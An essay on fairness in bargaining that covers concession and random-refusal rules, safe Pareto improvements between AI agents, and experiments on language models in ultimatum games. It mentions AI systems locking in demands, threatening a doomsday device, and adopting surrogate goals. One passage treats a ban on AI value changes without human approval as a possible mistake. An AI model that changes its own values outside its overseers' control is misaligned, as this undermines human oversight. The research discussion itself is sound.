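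Suppose the second agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) is biased against him. If the first agent gives in, she rewards him for that belief and gives other agents a reason to adopt it. But she can safely accept (10, 11). She gets 2 less than she thinks fair, and he gets 1 less than the 12 she thinks fair for him, so his idea of fairness has gained him nothing. He can accept the deal for the same reason, since she gets less than the 11 he thinks fair for her. Both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal.

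The general rule is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other agent also gets less than his. An agent can prepare a list of concessions that follows this rule. If she considers payoffs of 100 for her and 100 for him fair, her next choices might be (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step lowers both payoffs, hers more than his. He prepares a similar list starting from his own idea of fairness, and they take a deal that both can accept. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart, she stops well before the concessions become extreme, and there is no deal.

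In the electricity example, A thinks 77–23 is fair and B thinks 70–30 is. They could agree on 69 for A and 22 for B, which wastes 9 units but is much better than wasting all 100. A accepts less than 77 because B gets less than 23, and B accepts less than 30 because A gets less than 70.

An agent can follow this rule without an intrinsic fairness preference. She refuses the unfair deal because of how her policy affects the offers she gets. She still needs some standard of fairness, and Yudkowsky deliberately leaves that standard unspecified by assuming a "magical" solution to the bargaining problem. His rule limits the damage when two agents start from different standards, but it doesn't determine which standard is right.

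### Refusing at random

Intermediate deals like (10, 11) may not exist. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder can't propose one, but she can make unfair offers unprofitable by sometimes rejecting them.

Suppose one agent thinks that 10 each is fair, and the other proposes a deal that would give him 15 and her 4. If she accepts with probability p, he gets 15p on average, which is less than 10 if p is below 2/3. So she accepts with a probability just under 2/3. On average, he does slightly worse than if he had offered 10 each, and she gets nearly 2.7 instead of the nothing she would get by always refusing.

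Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, describes a rule for an ultimatum game over $10 and credits it to a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. The responder accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average.

| Offer | Probability of accepting, just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.1 |
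| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 |

Other rules would deter unfair offers too. A responder could accept an offer of 3 out of 10 with probability 30 per cent, an offer of 4 with probability 40 per cent, and so on up to half. The proposer would still do best by offering half, but the two would lose far more deals than under Samin's rule, where the responder accepts as often as possible without making an unfair offer worthwhile for the proposer.

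When the other side gets something without a deal, the responder has to allow for that. If he gets d without a deal, f from a fair one and t from the one he proposes, the probability must be below

(f − d) / (t − d)

For the (9, 14) offer, this is (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), again 2/3. An agent that may refuse at random can therefore accept the deal Yudkowsky turned down, as long as it accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time.

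The rule becomes harder to apply if the other side can make another offer. Suppose a proposer first tries to keep 9 dollars out of 10, and the responder accepts about half the time. If she refuses, he offers an even split, which she always accepts. He averages about 7 dollars, more than the 5 he would get by offering an even split first. Samin suggests refusing early offers outright and refusing at random only when the offer is final. But a proposer may also return with a better offer because he has learned something new, and the responder can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic.

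### Letting each side set the other's share

In the comments on Yudkowsky's proposal, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler version. Each agent names the outcome it considers fair, then receives the share the other named for it. If one names (12, 12) and the other (11, 13), the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the electricity example, A gets 70 and B gets 23, so only 7 units go to waste.

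Under this rule, an agent's claim affects only what the other agent gets, so the agent can't gain by making a greedy claim, but it also loses nothing by making an unfair one. Another commenter imagines agents called "pirates", who maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whichever option is worse for the other agent. A pirate could name 8 as the other agent's fair share and still collect his own 12. Agents could also threaten to lower each other's shares unless they got something in return, since they would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

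Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that skews its idea of fairness lowers its own payoff too, and even a tiny penalty is enough to deter a pirate. The smaller the penalty, the closer the two agents come to Armstrong's outcome, so with honest partners both would like it to be almost zero. Yudkowsky adds that the penalty has to be larger if some agents accept exploitative deals, since otherwise everyone has a reason to try such deals in the hope of meeting one of them. The objection to Armstrong's version seems right, because a rule that relies on the other agent's goodwill offers little protection when the two have different values, although no single penalty makes Yudkowsky's rule suit every population.

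Neither version preserves much of the total when the agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart. If each of two agents thinks it deserves 90 units out of 100, Armstrong's rule gives them 10 each and wastes 80.

### Unverifiable claims and early commitments

An agent can use these rules only if it knows what a deal is worth to the other side. Suppose a proposer would gain 15 from a deal but claims he would gain only 11, and the responder thinks his fair share is 10. If she believes him, she accepts with a probability just under 10/11, and he averages about 13.6, which is more than the share she considers fair. Samin advises refusing unfair demands outright when the responder knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, and accepting them with a cautiously low probability when she knows something. This protects the responder but loses some deals that would have benefited both sides.

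Lying about values can also change which division looks fair. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, B gets 23 units if it admits it can use only 30. If it claims it can use 43, it gets 30, which is all it can use.

Yudkowsky also requires an agent to count the other side's opportunities elsewhere before deciding that a deal would leave that side worse off. Suppose a buyer rejects a fair price for paperclips, and the seller punishes him by selling him only half as many, at a lower price. If the buyer can get the same deal next door, he ends up with all the paperclips he wanted and pays less than the fair price.

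The rules also assume that the other side knows the agent's policy and believes it. Samin argues that it makes no difference whether the other side committed to an offer first. A responder offered 4 out of 10 should accept with a probability just under 5/6 however the offer came about, and agents who understand this will not make such commitments.

A commenter on Samin's essay objects that its reasoning works equally well for the person making demands. The responder wants a policy that demands can't change, so that others will make fair ones, but the person making demands likewise wants a policy that refusals can't change, so that others will give in. Something else must break this tie, such as potential victims' ability to cooperate with each other, and it isn't clear which side such factors favour overall.

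Commitments are especially dangerous when each side makes them before seeing what the other has done. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each takes some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. Each could instead promise to back down if the other had made an incompatible demand, but might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

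In the online discussion of the agenda, Samin replies that smart agents would solve this problem by refusing unfair demands at random. DiGiovanni answers that random refusal would deter only an agent that expected it. The other agent may have committed while expecting a different policy, and it can no longer change course when it learns of its mistake.

DiGiovanni's reply seems persuasive, particularly when failure would be disastrous. In one of Samin's examples, two drivers head towards each other. The fair outcome is worth 2 to each, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way, and each loses 100 in a crash. If one driver gives way 97 per cent of the time when the other refuses to swerve, refusing is unprofitable. But if the other driver has already committed to not swerving, there is still a 3 per cent chance of a crash.

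### Making disagreement less costly

The agenda's alternative is to reduce the harm when bargaining fails, without settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off than their original strategies would have, whatever those were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

One method is to simulate a conflict instead of fighting it. The agents make the same demands as before, but if they can't agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. A second method is for an agent that expects threats to give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal whose frustration does no real harm, such as avoiding being hit by a water pistol. The agent designs its successor to take threats against this goal at least as seriously as threats against what the agent itself values. Threateners then have a reason to target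 the surrogate goal, so less is lost if they carry out the threat.

An appendix to DiGiovanni's agenda describes two agents negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. A demands half the influence over those values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Under their original strategies, the device goes off. They could agree in advance that, if their demands conflict, each will try to take control without using such a device. They would still fight, but they would avoid the worst outcome, and neither would have to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

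An agent might still refuse to take part, because the other side may demand more if failure does less harm, much as insured people may take more risks. One safeguard is to require each agent to make the same demand whether or not the other takes part. This may not be enough, because an agent could demand 60 per cent in both cases even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the other would not take part. Researchers haven't settled whether agents would need to rule this out as well.

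DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to use an improvement of this kind, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's. An agent can safely offer a less destructive fallback if the other side gains no more from the fallback than from having its demand met, because the offer then gives the other side no reason to provoke a conflict.

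However, the proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's policies would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that they don't expect agents who reject the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. One research question in the agenda is which of these assumptions are necessary. According to the agenda, advanced AI systems are likely to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but they or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, if an AI system were strictly banned from changing its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when no human could be reached.

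The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the group had started work on all parts of the agenda but had very little capacity for it. The theory also has an unsolved problem. Agents may have several safe Pareto improvements to choose from, some better for one side and some for the other, so they may have to bargain over which to use.

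## Do current AI systems show fairness preferences?

The AI systems most likely to bargain with people today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models first to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing, then to give answers that people rate as helpful. Researchers have had them play the ultimatum game since at least 2023. Many models make offers that look fair, and some refuse low ones. But a model that offers half in one version of the game may offer a tenth in another, which is hard to reconcile with a stable preference for fair division.

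### Offers and refusals

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. Depending on the prompt, the model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. As responder, the model had to name the smallest share worth accepting. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each combination at least 50 times and did not assign the models a personality.

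| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini plays almost exactly as theory prescribes for a selfish player. Llama 3.3 70B comes closest to the human average offer of about 40 per cent, but its average is misleading because it combines very different offers. With $10 at stake, it offered another AI about 92 per cent when playing for itself and about 20 per cent when advising a person.

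The offers behind the other averages also vary widely. The next table shows offers from two of the models, estimated from the trends that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the responses.

| Situation | DeepSeek, $10 | DeepSeek, $10,000 | Gemma, $10 | Gemma, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing for itself against an AI | 54% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| Playing for itself against a person | 50% | 50% | 11% | 29% |
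| Advising a person against an AI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 86% |
| Advising a person against a person | 49% | 46% | 0% | 7% |

DeepSeek offers people about half the money at every stake. A cautious, selfish player who expected people to refuse low offers might do the same. DeepSeek might instead care about fairness only towards people, but that would not explain why it offered another AI 54 per cent of $10. Gemma's offers follow no obvious principle. It would have a person give an AI nothing out of $10 but most of $10,000.

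DeepSeek also applies different standards in different roles. When it advised a person on what to offer an AI, it recommended offers that it would have refused as the responder. If the responder had been another copy of DeepSeek, the person would have received nothing.

Offers above half are hard to explain as inequity aversion. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a proposer who gives away 68 per cent does worse than with an even split, because he keeps less money and also ends up with less than the other player. Only someone who cared more about the other player than about himself, or who greatly feared a refusal, would make such an offer.

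Araujo and Uhlig report that the models' written explanations mostly treated rejection as the main danger and fairness as a way to avoid it. In one answer, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and offering an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. If this explanation is accurate, the generosity is instrumental and badly judged. But Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Some of the explanations also contained clear errors, such as calling the game zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat in a game played only once.

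### A newer model that refuses at a cost

Five of those six models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a larger, more recent system, GPT-5.4, as a bargaining partner for people in a laboratory in Osaka. The experiment was mainly about the people, but it also recorded what the model did.

The two players had up to three rounds to divide 100 points, and they took turns to propose. Each round of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. Selfish players can work out the solution backwards:

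- In round three, the first player could take all 100 points.
- In round two, she would therefore refuse anything below 60, which leaves the second player 40.
- Those 40 points are worth only 16 in round one, so the first player should open by offering 16.

GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points in 253 of 260 games. As second player, it refused 41 of the 260 opening offers that people made. In 40 of those 41 refusals, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused, even if the other player had accepted. It typically proposed to keep about 41 points in round two, worth about 17 in round one.

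Experimenters usually interpret such refusals by people as a sign that they care about fairness, but GPT-5.4's refusals may come from an arithmetic error. A player who worked backwards correctly but forgot to discount the 40 points to 16 would open by offering 40 and ask to keep 40 in round two, much as the model did. This error can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it would also lead a responder to refuse anything below 40. GPT-5.4 accepted more than 80 per cent of the offers below 50, and most of the offers it received were in the thirties.

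### Fitting the Fehr–Schmidt function to a model

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate inequity aversion in Gemma-7B, an older relative of the Gemma model above. They had it divide 2 to 10 units and repeated each game 100 times. They then compared its inequity-aversion parameters with typical human values.

| | Gemma-7B | People |
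|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.45 | 0.6–1.0 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.54 | 0.2–0.3 |

Gemma-7B seems more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the opposite of people, but neither estimate is reliable. The pattern would be remarkable if it held, because an aversion to being ahead is what separates a concern for fairness from envy.

Gemma-7B accepted practically any positive offer. A responder with α = 0.45 rejects offers below 24 per cent, so it would refuse 2 units out of 10. A responder that accepts even 1 unit out of 10 must have an α of 0.125 or lower. Its α could well be zero, because data from a responder that never refuses set only an upper limit on α.

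Corazzini and colleagues based β on the model's average offer as proposer, but a selfish proposer who fears refusal may also offer nearly half. A dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, would have removed that motive. The results show only that the model makes generous offers and accepts low ones, which could also reflect altruism or training to be agreeable.

### Assigned personalities

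Models change their offers dramatically when told what kind of person to be. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 openly available models one of five personality descriptions, which ranged from someone who puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues his own interests. As proposers, the models could split €40 evenly or keep €32 and offer €8.

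The share of even splits fell from 91 per cent under the mildest description to 17 per cent under the harshest. Among people who had played the same game and filled in a personality questionnaire, it fell from 90 to 34 per cent. The models reproduced the human pattern but exaggerated it. As responders, they accepted the €8 about 80 per cent of the time, and five models accepted it every time, whatever their assigned personality. These results are harder to compare with human behaviour because the paper gives contradictory accounts of whether selfish people accepted such offers more or less often.

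A model that splits the money evenly when told that it puts fairness first may just be following an instruction. Ferraz and colleagues also attribute the pattern to the prompts rather than to real motives. Models also differ greatly in their default behaviour. Averaged over all conditions, one small Gemma model chose the even split 2 per cent of the time, while the two fairest models chose it 86 per cent of the time.

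Some evidence suggests that models resist extreme roles. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When both players were told to be fair, they always agreed, nearly always in the first round and on equal terms.

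The greedy and selfless players almost always picked strategies that matched their role, but the divisions they reached were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences restrains the models. If so, the models have a tendency towards moderation that persists even when they are directly instructed to behave otherwise. However, the researchers set the expectations themselves. They assumed, for instance, that a greedy proposer keeps at least 70 per cent, but a model that keeps 65 per cent may just be following a milder definition of greed.

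### Moods and internal steering

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether emotions change a model's choices the way they change people's. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They induced each emotion either by describing it in the prompt or by shifting the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in a direction associated with that emotion.

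Inducing sadness or disgust in Qwen3-4B, either with a prompt or by altering its activations, made it refuse unfair offers more often, and inducing sadness made it give more in a dictator game. Human studies have found the same effects. But the two methods worked differently in other tasks. When the prompt described a feeling, the model reasoned calmly about how someone with that feeling ought to act and then exaggerated that behavior. For example, it refused every gamble after a prompt describing fear. Altering the activations had smaller, less reliable effects that looked more like those in people.

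Without any induced emotion, reasoning models tended to choose the option with the highest expected value. If this carries over to bargaining, models that reason before answering may play more selfishly unless the prompt or their training counteracts this. DeepSeek-R1 offered people half, so reasoning doesn't always lead to selfish play, though offering half can also be a cautious way to avoid refusal.

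Researchers can also directly change when a model refuses an offer. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B different shares of 100 tokens and recorded the share at which it began to accept.

| Condition | Accepts offers above about |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 |
| Prompt describing an altruistic person | 10 |
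| Prompt with worked examples of accepting and refusing | 10 to 40, depending on the mix |
| Altered activations | 30 to 60, as the researchers choose |

Fan and colleagues found the direction in which to push the activations by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether the model will accept an offer. The probe was right on 82 per cent of preference decisions outside its training data. The researchers call this direction "altruism", but a selfish responder also accepts low offers, so the direction may reflect only a tendency to accept.

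The highest setting supports this suspicion. At that setting, the responder accepts only offers above 60 tokens and so refuses an even split, which no Fehr–Schmidt inequity-averse responder would do. The intervention therefore doesn't simply strengthen or weaken a concern for equality.

Acceptance thresholds and opening offers can also vary with the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B began accepting at about 30 tokens in this experiment, but when Araujo and Uhlig asked it to name the minimum it would accept, its answers averaged 10 per cent. Fu and colleagues cite Sinha and others (2026), who found that average opening offers changed with the language of the prompt.

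People's choices also vary with the setup. Whether they refuse an offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered, and they give less when they are also allowed to take. Variation alone therefore can't prove that a model has no preference. But variation in people often makes sense as a response to something relevant, such as the proposer's intentions. Few principles of fairness would justify an agent giving another AI 92 per cent of $10 when playing for itself and 20 per cent when advising a friend. Models' choices also depend heavily on the prompt. According to Ferraz and colleagues, Xie and others (2025) found short descriptions that led models to reproduce the full range of human choices in several economic games. Such a model may still have a default, but that default is a weak basis for predicting its behaviour under someone else's prompt.

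### Does any of this deserve the word "intrinsic"?

A refusal is good evidence of an intrinsic preference only if the agent gives up something it values and has no audience. Language models' refusals in these experiments rarely meet even the first condition, because the dollars are imaginary and a model that refuses $2 loses nothing it was otherwise trying to get. GPT-5.4's refusals in Osaka come closer because they lowered its score in the game, but there is no evidence that it pursued points for any reason except that the prompt described a game about them.

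It is equally hard to test a model without an audience. Somebody always reads its answers, or might, whereas a person alone in a cubicle can believe that nobody will judge her. Developers have also trained the model to produce answers that readers approve of, and they had the most reason to reward pleasing answers to questions about what is fair.

A model that learned to be fair because raters rewarded fair answers could now pursue fair divisions for their own sake. Its training history wouldn't make that preference instrumental, just as natural selection doesn't make a human preference instrumental. To show that a model has such a preference, researchers would have to find it choosing the fair option when a different option would win more approval.

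### Four explanations for a fair answer

A model that offers half in the ultimatum game may be recalling a famous experiment. Economists have written about the game for more than forty years, and much of this work is probably in the training text. Araujo and Uhlig doubt that recall plays much part, because the models' explanations don't read as if they were repeating published results. This is weak evidence if the explanations don't reveal what produced the answer. Many of the explanations also name the game's subgame-perfect solution, so those models had recognised a textbook problem.

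Fan and colleagues found further signs of recognition inside Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that can be labelled. Features labelled as game theory, negotiation language and descriptions of research experiments were among the most active during the ultimatum game. This suggests that the model represented the game as a study and not just as a chance to get tokens. It doesn't show that the model was reciting results, because an AI system wrote the labels and the prompt itself sounded like an experiment.

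Imitation is a broader explanation. The model may continue the text as a typical person would, without recalling any particular study. This fits the effects of sadness and disgust, and how easily personality descriptions change the offers. It fits less well with offers of 92 per cent, which people almost never make.

Trained politeness explains those offers better. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that models trained on human ratings may have become too accommodating. A polite assistant would give too much and accept too little, as Gemma-7B did. It would also put its user first, and four of the six models offered less when advising a person than when playing for themselves. Mistral and Gemma did not clearly follow this pattern, and nobody compared the same model before and after training on human ratings, which would test the explanation directly.

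Finally, the model may have a consistent goal of dividing things fairly. It should then apply similar standards as proposer and responder, and at every stake, unless something relevant to fairness has changed. None of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment did. Mistral came closest as a responder, where it required roughly half on average, but its answers varied a lot, and as proposer it gave away 62 per cent.

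### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could disguise the ultimatum game as, for example, a scheduling problem. Two software agents would need to share computing time to finish separate jobs, and one would propose a schedule that the other could cancel for both. The payoffs would be the same as in the original game, but the prompt wouldn't contain sums of money, strangers or the words "accept" and "reject". If a model refused low offers only in the familiar version, recall would be the most likely reason.

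Changing the payoffs would also help. Suppose each of 10 tokens is worth $1 to the proposer and $4 to the responder. An even split of the tokens gives the proposer $5 and the responder $20, while giving the responder only 2 tokens leaves each with $8. A model that cared about equal payoffs would therefore offer 2 tokens instead of the usual 5, and the responder should accept.

To test whether a model would give up progress on a task to avoid an unfair division, experimenters could first give it a task that it reliably works hard at, such as fixing as many software faults as it can in limited computing time. It would then bargain over extra time. Refusing an offer would reduce the number of faults it could fix, and the experimenters could measure this loss. The model might still refuse because it predicts that its user would approve, so the test would be more convincing if the bargain were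 a minor step in a long job and nothing suggested that anyone was studying the model. Researchers could also dampen the model's internal feature that represents research experiments and check whether the refusals persisted.

The same model should play several games under the same conditions. Experimenters could estimate α from its refusals in the ultimatum game and β from its gifts in a dictator game, then use both to predict its behaviour in a third game before running it. An accurate prediction would be far better evidence of a preference than a good fit to the ultimatum game alone.

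None of the experiments described here disguised the ultimatum game, attached a real task to the outcome or used results in one game to predict results in another, though some took partial steps. Araujo and Uhlig report that Lorè and Heydari (2024) presented the same game in different settings, such as a summit between world leaders or a conversation between friends, but they were studying cooperation. The three-round game in Osaka is less familiar than the ultimatum game, though it too follows a published experiment, from 1989.

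### How people bargain with AI

People also have to decide whether to treat an AI fairly. In the Osaka experiment, 78 participants each played ten rounds. A third of the participants played against each other, and the rest played against GPT-5.4. For half of those facing the AI, its points earned nobody any money. For the other half, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to an AI's earnings in someone else's game, so an AI's points could earn money for another person.

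| | Human partner | AI partner | AI whose points may benefit a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer, out of 100 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits offered, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered an AI less than they offered a human and were only a third as likely to offer it an even split. Still, almost everyone offered it far more than the selfish solution of 16. Some of that must have been caution, since the AI could refuse, and there was little reason to be generous for the AI's sake because its points were worth nothing to anyone.

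As responders, people accepted low offers from an AI about as often as from a person. In the older experiments by Sanfey and colleagues, by contrast, people refused unfair offers from a computer less often than from a person. Other recent studies that Fu and colleagues review also had mixed results. Borthakur and others (2025) found that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than from a person, while Ozkes and others (2024) found little difference overall. In a study by Erlei and others (2022), many responders preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money.

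The clearest change in Osaka was that people accepted nearly every low offer when the AI's points could benefit somebody. Fu and colleagues suggest that they did so because refusing would now hurt a bystander as well as the AI. An inequity-averse responder might instead have refused more often, because a real person could now benefit from the larger share. Concern for the bystander's income seems to have outweighed any objection to the inequality.

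Participants may instead have been acting out of self-interest. To avoid hinting at what they expected, Fu and colleagues didn't tell participants directly that an AI's points could go to someone else. They said only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Anyone who thought this meant the AI they were bargaining with had a selfish reason to let it earn more. Each condition's 130 responses to opening offers came from just 26 people, so a few who misunderstood could have noticeably changed the results. Repeating the experiment and naming the beneficiary would show whether people become more forgiving of an AI when it bargains for someone else.

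## Should artificial agents with other goals be expected to value fairness?

Suppose a company builds an AI system whose only goal is to run as many weather simulations as it can, and the system has to bargain with others for computing time. That goal doesn't include anyone else's share, but the system might still come to value fair division. It could learn to do so from rewards or absorb the preference from human writing, its designers could build the preference in, or it could give itself the preference to bargain better.

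### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a simple form of reinforcement learning, Q-learning, to the ultimatum game.

Two simulated players meet again and again, taking turns as proposer. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder can choose any of the same three figures as her minimum. For each role, a player keeps a table that scores every action in every situation, where the situation is what the two players did in the previous round. He nearly always takes the action with the highest score, but one time in a hundred he chooses at random. After each round he updates the score of the action he took:

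new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (reward + g × best score available next round)

The learning rate, a, determines how quickly new results overwrite old experience. The discount factor, g, determines how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now.

Players with a low learning rate and a high discount factor mostly settled on half the sum. With a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a low option of a quarter of the sum, they chose half about 80 per cent of the time and the low option nearly all the rest. Players that gave little weight to future rewards settled on making and accepting low offers.

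The future matters because it gives the responder a reason to refuse. Suppose she has been accepting a low offer, l, in every round. If she insists on half, she loses l at once, but if the proposer then gives in, she gains 0.5 − l in every later round. Those gains are worth (0.5 − l) × g/(1 − g) to her now, so refusing pays if

(0.5 − l) × g/(1 − g) > l, or g > 2l

This rough calculation ignores the learning rate and assumes the proposer gives in after one refusal, but it fits two of the published results. Fair and low divisions were about equally common when l was 0.3 and g was 0.6, and when l was 0.45 and g was 0.9.

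The proposer has to learn from experience that low offers fail. If each new result overrides most of what he learned before, one lucky round can undo that lesson. When a and g were both 0.9, the players never settled reliably on any division.

These agents have learned a policy rather than a preference for fairness. Their scores record only their own rewards, so an agent would make the same choices if every unit were worth ten times as much to its partner. It refuses low offers because doing so leads to better ones later. If it used the same scores in a single anonymous game, it might refuse low offers there too, much as Binmore and Swierzbinski think people do, but after enough such games it would learn to accept them.

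The available options also favour an even split. While both players are still choosing at random, a proposer earns 0.33 on average by offering half, compared with 0.23 by offering 0.3 and 0.20 by offering 0.8. A responder who insists on 0.8 gets nothing two times out of three. Both players therefore abandon 0.8 early, which leaves half as the only option above 0.3. If responders could also insist on 0.6, they might hold out for that for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers are continuous and leave that case to later work.

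They conclude that the pursuit of accumulated reward is enough to explain fair behaviour in people. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe a second model that supports this conclusion, in which players on a grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and the minimum offers they will accept. But the researchers concede that behavioural experiments have not tested the foundations of this approach well enough, and that other learning rules might reproduce the same patterns.

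The weather system could learn to bargain fairly in this way without changing its goal. It would have no reason to be fair to a partner who could not refuse or whom it would never meet again.

### Building fairness in

Designers can also write the preference into the agent. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) did this with the Fehr–Schmidt utility function. Economists call an agent with this function *Homo egualis*, in contrast to the selfish *Homo economicus*. De Jong and his co-authors argued that software that bargains or allocates resources for people may fail if it ignores what people consider fair.

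They extended the ultimatum game to n players who divide a sum between them, any of whom can reject the result. An agent's dislike of being behind is averaged over the other n − 1 players. If it is the worst off, the smallest share of the total that it accepts is

α / (αn + n − 1)

With α = 0.6, the agent insists on at least 27 per cent of the total in a pair, 16 per cent in a group of three and 4 per cent in a group of ten. An equal share also shrinks as the group grows, but the agent's minimum shrinks faster, from 55 per cent of an equal share in a pair to 40 per cent in a group of ten.

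De Jong and colleagues modified the Nash demand game so that an agent with too small a share could cancel the deal for everyone, even if the demands fitted within the total. They report that their agents learned divisions compatible with those that people choose. This shows that simple learners can work out what the function implies, but it is not new evidence about why people are fair.

Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave a similar function to neural networks that played two simple video games in groups. In one game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, which earned the cleaner nothing. In the other, apples stopped growing back if players picked too many. Selfish learners did badly in both. Inequity aversion helped the groups cooperate. Agents that disliked being ahead were more willing to clean the river, and agents that disliked being behind punished players who picked too much.

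These preferences are intrinsic by construction if the agent chooses by the function. Designers can easily guarantee this in a small program. In a large neural network, they control the reward during training, and the network may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward, such as avoiding punishment. A benefit to the group also doesn't give the owner of a single agent a reason to build the preference in, since the agent that cleans the river does the work while all the agents get apples.

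### Strict and generous AI agents among people

If designers build fairness into an agent, they have to choose whether it should make fair offers or insist on receiving them. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, compared the two in a population with 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human responders. These simulated humans never swap roles, and tend to copy whoever earns the most in their role. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and responders either insist on half or accept a tenth. The AI agents are either generous proposers, which always offer half, or strict responders, which always insist on it.

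Strict AI responders spread fairness much better than generous AI proposers. When players copied each other almost at random, a single strict responder was enough to make both human groups fair. Under the strongest selection that Song and colleagues tested, where players almost always copied higher earners, it took about 58 strict responders. Generous proposers had no effect at that level, however many there were.

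Generous AI proposers don't make people fairer because they don't change anyone's incentives. A human responder gets half from a generous AI whether or not she rejects low offers, and a human proposer can still offer a tenth to anyone who will accept it. A strict AI responder rejects low offers, so some of them now fail, which gives human proposers a reason to offer more. Once human proposers have switched to offering half, human responders lose nothing by being strict, and they start to copy the AI. This last step assumes that people copy an AI as readily as they copy each other.

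However, the figure of 58 looks too low given the model's own payoffs. If all 100 human responders accept a tenth, a low offer is accepted 100 times out of 158 and earns 0.57 on average, more than the 0.5 from a fair offer. Fair offers earn more only when there are over 80 strict AI responders, or 44 per cent of all responders. With only 58, and selection this strong, stingy proposers would become fair only through extraordinary luck.

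Song and colleagues also tried an AI proposer that knows each responder's minimum and offers half only to those who insist on it, so lenient responders lose money. About eight of these agents were enough under the strongest selection, though the payoffs again suggest a larger number, since strict responders earn more than lenient ones only when there are more than 25 such agents.

This AI proposer acts exactly as a selfish proposer with perfect information would, so it rewards people for being known to refuse low offers, as in Nowak and colleagues' model of reputation. In this setting, a well-informed AI system could make people fairer without valuing fairness itself.

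A strict AI responder earns nothing when it refuses an offer. Its owner bears that loss, while all the other responders benefit from the better offers that refusals encourage. A company would therefore have little reason to deploy one unless a regulator required it or paid for it.

### Habits inherited from human writing

Language models learn from text written by people who mostly approve of fair division, so they may learn to divide things fairly without anyone intending it. In some experiments, many models offer about half of what is being divided, but their offers change with the wording of the prompt. Copying this behaviour would not be enough to make fairness one of a model's goals.

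Human writing also includes the words of hagglers and swindlers, and textbook proofs that a proposer should offer one cent. A model that predicts text well has to be able to imitate all of these, which requires it to understand what people mean by fairness but not to value it. Later training would have to make the model pursue fairness whichever character the prompt suggests.

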